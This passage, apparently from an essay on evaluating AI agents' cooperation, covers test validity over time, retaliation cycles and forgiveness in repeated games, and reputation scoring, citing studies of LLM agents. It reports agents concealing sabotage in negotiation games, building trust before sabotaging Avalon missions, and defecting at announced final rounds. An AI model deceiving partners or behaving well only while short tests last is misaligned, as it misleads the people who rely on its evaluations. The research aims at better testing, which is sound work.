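After five years, one test is nearly useless and the other still predicts about as well as an ordinary hiring test. But a study of 41 agents, the number Kumar and colleagues used, has a standard error of roughly 0.15 on each coefficient, so the difference between the two columns would be hard to detect even then. Running each agent more often would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of agents.

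In *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta proposed looking at how each person's performance changes as well as how the group's correlations change. They found systematic trends over time in the performance of individual insurance salespeople. This is evidence that changes in rank are not only noise, and it suggests plotting each agent's results month by month before calculating any correlation.

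Whether early prediction appears to hold up also depends on whether later outcomes are recorded separately for each period or as running totals. Most studies of college students correlate admission tests with each year's grades separately, and the correlation falls over the four years. Butler and McCauley (1987) found no such fall at a US military academy. Humphreys, who had done much of the earlier work, found this puzzling and suspected that the grades were cumulative averages. A cumulative average still contains the first year's grades, so anything that predicted those grades will still correlate with it. The same problem arises with agents. If agent B's supplier takes three months to notice, agent A earns more than B each month from the fourth month on, but A's total only catches up with B's in the sixth. A tester who recorded only running totals would learn of the reversal three months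 late.

### Does the person change, or the task?

Psychologists have two main explanations for falling validity. The changing-person explanation is that practice changes people's abilities, and changes some people's more than others'. A test taken before training therefore describes abilities that the trainees no longer have. The changing-task explanation is that abilities stay the same but the work requires different ones over time. For example, a task may depend on understanding instructions at first and on manual speed later.

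If people change, the employer can give the same test again and use the new scores. But if the task changes, new scores on the old test are no better than the old scores, and the employer needs a test of what the later work requires.

In 1974, Dunham used a laboratory task to try to separate two explanations for why prediction declines over time: people's abilities change, or the task does. If people change, a test taken after training should predict the last trial about as well as a test taken before training predicts the first. The later test predicted the last trial better than the earlier test did, but not as well as the earlier test predicted the first trial. Changes in people's abilities therefore explained only some of the decline. Dunham found no support for the explanation that the task changes.

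In college data, by contrast, tests that students took in their final year for admission to graduate school still predicted their first-year grades better than they predicted their final-year grades. Scores on the college and graduate admission tests, taken about four years apart, correlated .86, so the students' relative abilities had barely changed. What it takes to get good grades seems to have changed instead.

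The most direct evidence comes from *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018), which used up to four consecutive years of students' high-school test scores and their grades from the four years of college that followed. These data made it possible to vary the age of the test score while holding the year of the grades fixed, or the reverse. The age of the score made only a modest difference, while changes in what determined performance had a much stronger effect. This favours changing tasks over changing abilities as the reason prediction weakens over time, at least for cognitive tests and college grades. Cognitive abilities are especially likely to produce this result, because psychologists regard them as among the most stable human traits (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024, *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*).

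In Ackerman's theory, the answer depends on the task. If a task is consistent enough to become automatic, general intelligence should matter less with practice, while perceptual speed and physical coordination should matter more. If the task keeps presenting new problems, intelligence should continue to matter. Keil and Cortina tested this in 2001 and found that validity declined for both kinds of task, contrary to the second prediction.

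Humphreys also suggested an explanation based on competition within a group. People who see that they are behind work harder, and people who are ahead ease off, so everyone moves towards the group's average. The test then loses validity within the group, but the people it selected may remain better than those it rejected. If they do, an employer would be wrong to drop the test. The explanation suits pilot trainees and law students, who can see how the others are doing, but explains little about laboratory volunteers who never meet.

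### Which explanation fits an AI agent

An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed while it works, so strictly speaking the agent's abilities don't change with practice as a pilot's do. They can change if its owner replaces the model. Even with fixed weights, an agent's conduct can change with the situation. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated until the announced last round and then stopped, with the same weights throughout.

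This is closest to the changing-task explanation, which I think carries over better, though the task here has to include the counterpart. In the first deal, an agent needs to find terms that suit a stranger. By the twelfth, it may need to keep an awkward promise, explain a late delivery or deal with a supplier that remembers being misled. A test made up of short games between strangers covers the first situation much better than the later ones, so its validity could fall even if the agent behaved the same way every month.

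The changing-person explanation still partly applies, because an agent can change while its weights stay the same. It may keep notes on past deals, and its owner may rewrite its instructions. An agent that has noted three broken promises may bargain differently from a copy with an empty memory. The size of this effect probably varies between agents, as the effect of practice does between people, and that variation would disturb their rank order. Owners could also produce something like Humphreys's drift towards the average. Firms have more reason to change an agent's instructions when it does badly, so the worst agents would tend to improve most.

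The studies above apply to AI agents only by analogy, since they followed workers, students and laboratory volunteers. Most of them also used tests of ability. Cooperation depends as much on what an agent is disposed to do as on what it can do, and the evidence on ability may not transfer to cooperation even among humans. In US Army data from 1986, adding temperament scales to a cognitive test did not improve the prediction of soldiers' core technical skill, where validity stayed at .63, but it raised the validity for personal discipline from .16 to .35. The army measured temperament and performance at the same time, so these figures don't show how long the advantage lasts.

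If early scores predict later outcomes less well, the agents may have changed or their dealings may now require something different, and these two explanations are easier to separate for AI agents than for people. When people retake a test, practice alone can raise their scores, by as much as three-fifths of a standard deviation within two weeks in one set of army tests. With an AI agent, a tester can save a copy with its memory and instructions at the end of each month, test the copy and delete it, so the working agent never sees the test. Comparing every month's scores with every month's outcomes would produce the same kind of grid that Dahlke and colleagues had for students. If the twelfth month's scores predict that month's outcomes much better than the original scores do, the agents have changed. If old and new scores predict them equally badly, the outcomes now depend on something the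 test doesn't measure.

The tester could then vary what each side remembers separately, for instance by clearing the agent's memory while its counterpart keeps a year of records, or the reverse. A cleared agent would do badly partly because it no longer knew what it had promised, so the comparison would need a version of the agent that receives the contract and order history but not its own notes.

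## How retaliation starts, continues and ends

A retaliation cycle is a run of harmful moves in which each side responds to the other's last one. It can start without anyone intending harm. Each side's memory matters most after something has gone wrong, because an agent can only respond to a harmful move it knows about.

Suppose agent A, the honest buyer, and its supplier both play tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates in the first deal and then copies the other's previous move. In the third month, a software fault makes A send a false forecast.

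| Month | Agent A | Supplier | A's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

From the third month on, each side gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Neither strategy harms first on purpose, but neither has a way to stop retaliating, so the alternation lasts until another mistake or the end of the relationship. Axelrod called this an echo effect. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, repeat an example from the Cold War in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake and Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. A short, sharp rise in tension followed.

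A second mistake can end the cycle or make it worse. If the side that is due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both cooperate again. If the side that is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on, until a further mistake brings back the alternation. Let each side make a mistake with a small probability *e* in every deal. The pair then moves from cooperation to alternation with probability 2*e*, since either side's mistake will do it, but from alternation back to cooperation with probability *e*, since only one side's mistake will. For these movements to balance in the long run, the pair must spend twice as much time alternating as cooperating. The same argument applies to mutual defection, so the shares are a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the average gain is

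¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The error rate affects only how soon the pair reaches this result. If each side errs in 1 per cent of deals, the expected gain is 2.99 in the first deal, 2.88 in the twelfth and 2.58 in the fiftieth. A short test would therefore reveal almost no problem with a strategy that eventually loses a quarter of the value of cooperation.

### How much forgiveness an agent can afford

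One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which answers a defection by cooperating with some probability *g*. Too much generosity invites exploitation, and the payoffs set the limit. A counterpart that defects once and then cooperates gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. In the next deal the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the counterpart 3. A single defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

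3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, or *g* ≤ 1/3.

A counterpart that always defects gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating if *g* ≤ 1/2. Generous tit-for-tat uses the smaller of the two limits on *g*, so the agent can forgive one defection in three.

That figure assumes that the next deal is certain to happen. If it happens with probability *w*, the expected punishment falls to 3*w*(1 − *g*), and the limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3*w*). At *w* = 0.9 the agent can forgive about 26 per cent of defections, and at *w* = 2/3 it can't forgive any. Below 2/3, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter a single defection, although a counterpart that never forgives can deter defection down to *w* = 0.5.

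A little forgiveness greatly reduces the loss from a mistake. During the alternation, the two sides together earn 5 points per deal instead of 6. At *w* = 0.9 the relationship lasts ten deals on average, counting from the mistake, so two strict players lose 10 points between them. If both forgive 26 per cent of the time, the cycle lasts three deals on average and they lose 3 points.

Another remedy is contrition, in which an agent that knows it made a mistake accepts the punishment and doesn't answer it. In the example, A would cooperate in the fifth month, and the pair would lose 2 points in all from the mistake. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these remedies using computer tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. It found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against strategies that had not adapted to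 errors, but that contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively against strategies that had adapted. Contrition only helps if the agent at fault knows it made the mistake, and an AI agent may never learn that one of its tools sent the wrong figure.

### What people do when moves can go wrong

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity on 184 people, who each played 53 rounds with a computer program whose response times imitated a person's. In each round, both sides could give away up to ten coins, each worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. One version of the program returned exactly as many coins as the participant had last given, and the other returned one more. In some conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds, and only the giver knew.

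Without such errors, participants gave the strict partner an average of 7.63 coins and the generous one 6.77, a difference that could be due to chance. With errors, gifts to the strict partner fell to between 4.60 and 5.47 coins, depending on whose gifts the computer changed, while gifts to the generous partner stayed between 6.30 and 6.81. Participants also rated the strict partner as less kind and generous when there were errors, although its program followed the same rule throughout. In a long relationship, giving one extra coin per round was enough to offset the errors.

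In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed the other player's, so they had to guess whether a defection was deliberate.

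Players usually kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. In the treatments with errors where the payoffs could support cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds straight after it, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. After they had started to punish, players went back to cooperating in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent in the games without errors. Some of the comparison games came from earlier experiments with other payoffs and shorter horizons, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. In the study's own treatments with the highest benefit from cooperation, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight.

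The common cooperative strategies were slower to punish than tit-for-tat, and many players waited for two defections in a row before punishing. An estimated 65 per cent used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent in the games without errors. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues later reanalysed the data and attributed most of the remaining support for tit-for-tat to a similar strategy they call Payback. Under either analysis, people used a longer memory to be slower to punish, whereas AI agents with longer memories have often been quicker to retaliate.

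### AI agents that see more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight AI models by having copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which both players do best if both claim a high amount, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other.

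In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in two of the games when agents could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds | Trust game, 2 rounds | Trust game, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
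| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 100 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 | 100 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 | 85.3 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 | 20.6 | 28.7 | 3.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five models cooperated in practically every move once they could see at least one past round, so a tester who used only this game, with some record in view, would have called them equally reliable. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B ranked second with a short record and fourth with a long one, while Mistral-7B rose from sixth to second because its cooperation hardly changed. The drops also vary widely in size, and the count of 18 includes small ones such as Mistral-7B's 3 points. Some memory was still necessary, since no model cooperated in more than 14.5 per cent of moves in the trust game when it had no record.

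Liu and colleagues argue that one hostile move provokes retaliation, and both moves then stay in the visible record for many rounds, making further hostile moves more likely. To test whether the record's length or its content was responsible, they kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though less when they left in more real rounds. So the content matters. But a record of 78 friendly rounds, even an invented one, is also a good reason to trust someone, so an agent that responded to it was not necessarily correcting a fault.

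They also paired agents that could see 2 rounds with agents that could see 80. The agent that saw more rounds cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game. An agent's chance of ending a cycle of retaliation therefore depends on its memory settings as well as its model, and test results from one setting may not hold under another.

Asking models to reason before they moved often made things worse. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9 per cent of moves in the trust game when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't. But Liu and colleagues chose the game with the largest penalty for each model. Reasoning also sometimes helped, as when it raised Gemma-3-12B's average earnings in the same game from 4.07 to 6.32 a round.

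Finally, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken only from the public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 rounds in view rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, reaching 100 per cent in the trust game. Since 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Playing against copies of itself would not show whether it had become easy to exploit.

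### Provocation, apology and repair

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, deliberately provoked an agent. Two agents running Gemini Pro each chose a quantity for ten rounds, and every unit earned 15 minus their combined quantity. If each agent makes its best reply to the other, both choose 5 and each earns 25 a round. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents began at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round without communicating.

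In the sixth round, the researchers raised the counterpart's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable response to the agent's 3.75. The agent retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5. In the seventh round, they cut the counterpart's quantity to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. As the announced end approached, the agent raised its quantity again, to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25, its best reply, in the tenth. Yao and colleagues describe illustrative runs and give no number of repeats. A prompt they used for cooperation in a related game also told agents to punish exploitation, so the agent may have retaliated because it was told to.

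In that test the counterpart made amends by giving something up. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied whether words can also make amends. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message, and asked for the next move. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation. The table covers agents that had just exploited a cooperating counterpart and then apologised.

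| Model | Apologiser cooperates next | Counterpart cooperates next | Apologisers that paid, when they could | Both cooperate after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated after apologising, but a third of GPT-5.5's counterparts and more than half of Gemini's defected anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated more often after apologising (73 per cent) than after exploiting a counterpart without an apology (41 per cent). After mutual defection, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it had apologised (49 per cent) than when it had not (94 per cent).

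With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, both sides cooperated every time after a payment. When 22 Gemini agents apologised without paying, only four of their counterparts cooperated. The agents chose whether to pay, so this doesn't prove that payment caused the recovery. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with both sides cooperating in 9 of 16 cases without payment.

Some failures look like confusion about the game. Claude sometimes proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. In ten cases it apologised after a round in which both had cooperated, and both then defected, so a message meant to prevent a cycle of retaliation can start one.

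### Measuring a cycle

These experiments contain the material for four measures of how an agent handles conflict.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What one real deal can show |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Number of deals before the agent's first harmful move | Whether the first move is harmful |
| Length | Deals from the first harmful move until both sides have cooperated twice running | Nothing |
| Recovery | Share of cycles that end within a fixed number of deals, such as five | Nothing |
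| Value lost | What both sides would have earned by cooperating throughout, minus what they did earn | The loss in that deal |

A measure of onset needs a rule for agents that make no harmful move during the test. Leaving them out would make the group look less cooperative than it is, so testers can report the share of agents still cooperating after each deal. If each side errs by accident in 1 per cent of deals, 79 per cent of pairs get through the first twelve deals without an error. Testers should also record whether the other side had harmed the agent first. They should not announce the last deal, because doing so can cause harmful moves, as it did with Gemini.

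An agent's recovery from conflict can be measured only after it has been in one, and waiting for conflicts to arise naturally takes a long time. Forcing one harmful move, as Yao and colleagues did, gives every agent the same conflict at the same point.

Ufeoshi and colleagues used an even quicker test of whether an agent retaliates. They described a past deal and asked for one move. In their second experiment, Mistral agents that had just been exploited defected in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini agents in 39, Claude agents in 28 and GPT-5.5 agents in 2. If these rates stayed the same throughout a cycle, and the side that had just defected always went back to cooperating, a cycle would last about sixty deals between Mistral agents, three between Gemini agents, two between Claude agents and one between GPT-5.5 agents. But the rates probably change, because Liu and colleagues found that the same model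 can behave quite differently when it sees a longer record, and the record grows with every deal in a real cycle. The one-move test gives a useful early estimate, which a tester would need to check against cycles that agents actually play out.

### When retaliation is useful

None of these measures should reward an agent simply for never retaliating. Against a counterpart that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 in every deal, while tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first deal and 1 in each one after. An agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row can also be exploited. A counterpart that defects in every other deal never provokes it, and earns an average of 4 a deal while the agent earns 1.5. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the strategies that do best when errors occur are generally the most forgiving, but that their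 forgiveness makes them easier to exploit. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, players who always defected earned the most in the treatment where the benefit of cooperation was smallest.

Retaliation is useful if it makes exploitation unprofitable and stops when the other side returns to cooperation. The Gemini agent's response to provocation meets both conditions. If the agent had kept its quantity at 3.75, the counterpart would have earned 31.6 a round by producing more, compared with 28.1 from cooperating. When the agent retaliates by raising its own quantity to 5, the counterpart earns only 24.6 from the same increase. Retaliation becomes a fault when it is a full-strength response to an obvious accident, or when it continues after the counterpart has made amends.

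A tester can separate these cases by running each agent against several scripted counterparts: one that defects once by accident and then cooperates, one that defects every other deal, and one that always defects. A good agent would return to cooperation quickly with the first and limit its losses with the other two. An overall cooperation rate can't distinguish such an agent from one that forgives every counterpart half the time.

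A well-judged deterrent can still protect cooperation that harms others. If the two Gemini agents had been companies selling to the public, the punishment in the sixth round would have enforced a cartel, and the four measures would still have shown a short cycle, a full recovery and little value lost.

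## How a reputation builds up and what it records

A party that has been cheated can retaliate only in its own later deals with the agent that cheated it. A reputation can also make the same act affect the agent's deals with parties it has never met. Suppose agent B, the buyer that hides its forecasts, wants to start buying from a second packaging supplier. Before the second supplier can act on B's deception, the first has to notice it and report it accurately, someone has to combine that report with others, and the second supplier has to read the result. In the running example, noticing the deception alone takes three months.

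### From reports to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to combine reports:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of deals reported as such. The formula comes from treating each deal as a chance event that turns out well with some fixed but unknown probability. Before any deals, every probability from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. The reports then shift the weight towards some values, in a pattern that statisticians call a beta distribution, and the score is its average. A new agent starts at 0.5. Seven good deals and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

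An agent with a clean record reaches a score of 0.9 after 8 good deals, since 9/10 = 0.9. Each bad deal raises that number by nine, so an agent with two bad deals needs 26 good ones (27/30 = 0.9). At one deal a month, the first agent takes 8 months and the second takes 28, including its two bad deals.

The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An agent with 8 good deals and no bad ones scores 0.9, and so does an agent with 80 good deals and 8 bad ones, but the standard deviation of the beta distribution is about 0.09 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Anyone who uses scores as a criterion should therefore also keep the counts of good and bad deals.

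Slow detection puts errors into the counts of good and bad deals. After three months, the supplier has reported three good deals with agent B, so B's score is 0.8, the same as honest agent A's. In the fourth month the supplier discovers B's misconduct. If it reports only that month's deal as bad, B's score falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If it can also correct the first three reports, the score falls to 1/6, or 0.17. A system that takes one rating straight after each deal and never revises it will overrate any agent whose misconduct takes time to discover.

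The formula also assumes that an agent's chance of behaving well never changes, which ElSalamouny (2009) describes as a static model. Gemini 3 Pro broke that assumption in Affonso's games, where it cooperated until an announced last round. Jøsang and Ismail address the problem with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies all the old evidence each time a new report comes in. The table compares no forgetting with a factor of 0.9.

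| | No forgetting | Factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Good deals a new agent needs to reach 0.9 | 8 | 16 |
| Score after 100 good deals | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Score after two bad deals following those 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Further good deals needed to get back to 0.9 | None | 22 |

Without forgetting, an agent with 100 good deals and no bad ones can cheat ten times in a row and still have a score above 0.9. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, two bad deals lower the score noticeably right away, but the evidence never adds up to more than ten deals' worth, so the score can't rise above 11/12. With a factor of 0.8, the ceiling is 6/7, so no agent can reach 0.9. The choice of factor depends on how quickly agents are likely to change.

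Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports about expensive deals. Suppose an agent completes eight honest deals worth $100 each and then cheats on one worth $10,000. If every deal counts equally, its score is 9/11, or 0.82. If each $100 counts as one deal, its score is 9/110, or 0.08. They also suggest giving less weight to reports from parties with a poor or short record. Under their formula, ten good reports from a party that has itself earned eight good reports and no bad ones count as four, and reports from a party that has earned no good reports count as nothing.

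Neither adjustment stops people who prepare carefully. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

### What eBay's ratings picked up and what they missed

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. At those rates, a seller of 100 items a week would be selling about 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or 72 after four weeks of decline. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and had much less effect.

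The first finding shows that buyers read the record, or at least that something about the seller changes when the record does. It is harder to interpret why later complaints arrive faster. Sellers with a spotless record have more to protect, so they may take less care once they have lost it. If so, a bad reputation partly causes the conduct it later records, and a tester can't treat the rating as a passive measurement.

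Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. They may have stopped trying because they were about to go, or left because business had gone badly. Either way, a study of only the sellers still trading after two years will miss many of the worst ones. A study of AI agents would have the same gap if it collected reputations only from agents still in use.

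Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in the working-paper version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, pointed out that sellers who leave may return under a new identity. Their model also implied that better sellers have more to gain from "buying a reputation", which means collecting favourable ratings as a buyer before starting to sell. Their evidence was broadly consistent with this. A buyer's rating mostly reflects prompt payment, so it is weak evidence of whether the same person will describe goods honestly.

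Many bad deals never reach the record. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose 90 of a seller's 100 buyers are satisfied, and 60 per cent of the satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20 per cent of the others do. The record will show 54 good deals and 2 bad ones, which gives a score of 0.95. Complete reporting would have given 0.89. Partly for this reason, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, say it is unclear how many transactions it takes before ratings reveal what kind of seller someone is.

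Nosko and Tadelis also found a harm that sellers' scores can't capture. Buyers judge the whole marketplace by a single purchase, and some stop using it after a bad one. If ten buyers leave, and each would have made twenty more purchases from other sellers, those sellers lose 200 sales while the score of the seller responsible doesn't change. Similarly, a firm that loses money to one deceptive AI agent may stop letting agents negotiate for it at all, and most of the lost business would have gone to honest agents.

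### Agents that knew whom to distrust

An accurate record has no effect unless agents use it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) separates forming an accurate record from using it, in a set of negotiation games called TASMAN. Five agents, representing parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community, negotiate over a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal needs four of the five votes, and the game ends after 15 rounds if there is no deal. One agent secretly wants no deal and has to hide this behind plausible objections. The same five agents play 20 different games in a row, and they carry over only the private score each keeps for each of the others.

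Agents produced the scores in one of three ways. They reported good and bad conduct, which the beta formula turned into scores using a forgetting factor of 0.9, or they filled in a rubric, or they used their own criteria. One rubric item was how often a party voted no when its vote alone decided the outcome.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models they tried either reached a deal nearly every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main version of the games, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The beta formula wasn't always the best method, but it was the only one that stayed above 89 per cent for both models with every set of instructions. It worked mainly by raising the honest agents' scores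 to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a newcomer's, because agents reported much less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. So AI agents under-report bad conduct too, although here the saboteur still usually ranked last.

The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal in the version with one hard bargainer, an honest agent that holds out for more than its minimum.

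| What the agents had | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| Beta scores, no advice on using them | 35.5 | 45.0 |
| Beta scores with advice | 68.5 | 46.0 |
| Advice, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0 | 31.0 |
| Advice, but random scores | 55.5 | 33.5 |

With advice, Grok gained 23 points whether it used beta scores or its own criteria. Without advice, no method raised agreement by more than chance could explain for either model. The last two rows show that the advice had to draw on real information to help. Gemini identified the saboteur very accurately when it used its own criteria, but it gained at most 16 points and showed no reliable gain in the version with two hard bargainers.

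To check whether the advice worked by improving the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the version with one hard bargainer, so nearly all of the gain came from advised agents using the scores differently.

Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and four votes were enough to pass it. But honest agents accepted one another's proposals only about half the time. If each of the other three honest agents independently accepts a proposal 55 per cent of the time, all three will accept it 17 per cent of the time. Some agents held out for better terms even though they trusted the proposer. Others reasoned that the saboteur would vote no and the deal would fail regardless, when their own vote could have passed it.

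Reputation is imperfect evidence that an agent cooperates well. In TASMAN, honest agents gave each other good scores but failed to reach agreement in around half of their games. A Grok saboteur was also somewhat harder to detect than a Gemini one, so an agent's score depends on its skill at concealment as well as its intentions.

### The same partner or a new one

A firm might hope that reputation encourages strangers to cooperate, as repeated dealing does for regular partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using six AI models instructed to maximise their own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they got new partners every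 round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds.

The models averaged 0.07 in single games, 0.59 under repetition and 0.32 under reputation, on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The margins of error are around 0.14 for the last two. The models also ranked in a very different order.

| Model | Same partners | New partners with a record |
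|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.627 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.535 | 0.399 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.344 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.71, which could easily be chance with six models and differences this small. There is no sign here that success with a regular partner predicts success among strangers.

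A record of moves needs interpretation. If a supplier refuses to honour a discount because agent B obtained it by deception, the supplier's record shows a broken promise, and a reader who doesn't know about B's conduct will think less of the supplier. In theory, a reader can tell punishment from exploitation if the record also includes the partners' own histories and their partners' histories. But when Tewolde and colleagues added this information, the average fell to 0.23. In separate tests on the prisoner's dilemma, agents also cooperated more under reputation when they saw fewer past rounds, which fits what Liu and colleagues found for longer records between regular partners.

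Agents also gained surprisingly little from a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet. This may be partly because partners without a history appear only at the start, before anyone has been exploited. Agents did punish bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, so an agent in such a population would lose a lot by defecting.

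### Reputations that don't reflect the agent

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) shows how a reputation can form with hardly anything to record. Five agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority's missions. Each game assigned roles at random and revealed them at the end. The agents then wrote notes about each other, which they could consult in later games.

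By the twentieth game, the notes contained 76 favourable words about the agent called Alice and 29 about the one called Eve. Over the next thirty games, the two agents with the best reputations got 46 per cent more places on missions than the two with the worst, or 38 per cent more if the times agents chose themselves are excluded. All five agents ran on GPT-5.1 with the same settings, so Alice was not designed to be more trustworthy than Eve. The gap must have come from the roles they happened to draw, early impressions and how the agents then interpreted these in their notes. The notes depended heavily on roles. For example, other agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after he had played on the good side, but never after he had played on the bad one.

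The notes may still have been useful. In matched sets of games with five to ten players, saboteurs won 40 of 60 games when agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't, though the difference could be luck. The agents noticed the danger of relying on past games, and one warned in the thirty-fifth game that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Saboteurs also exploited trust within a game. They let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games with more reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 games with low effort. A measure that stopped after the early missions would have rated these agents as cooperative.

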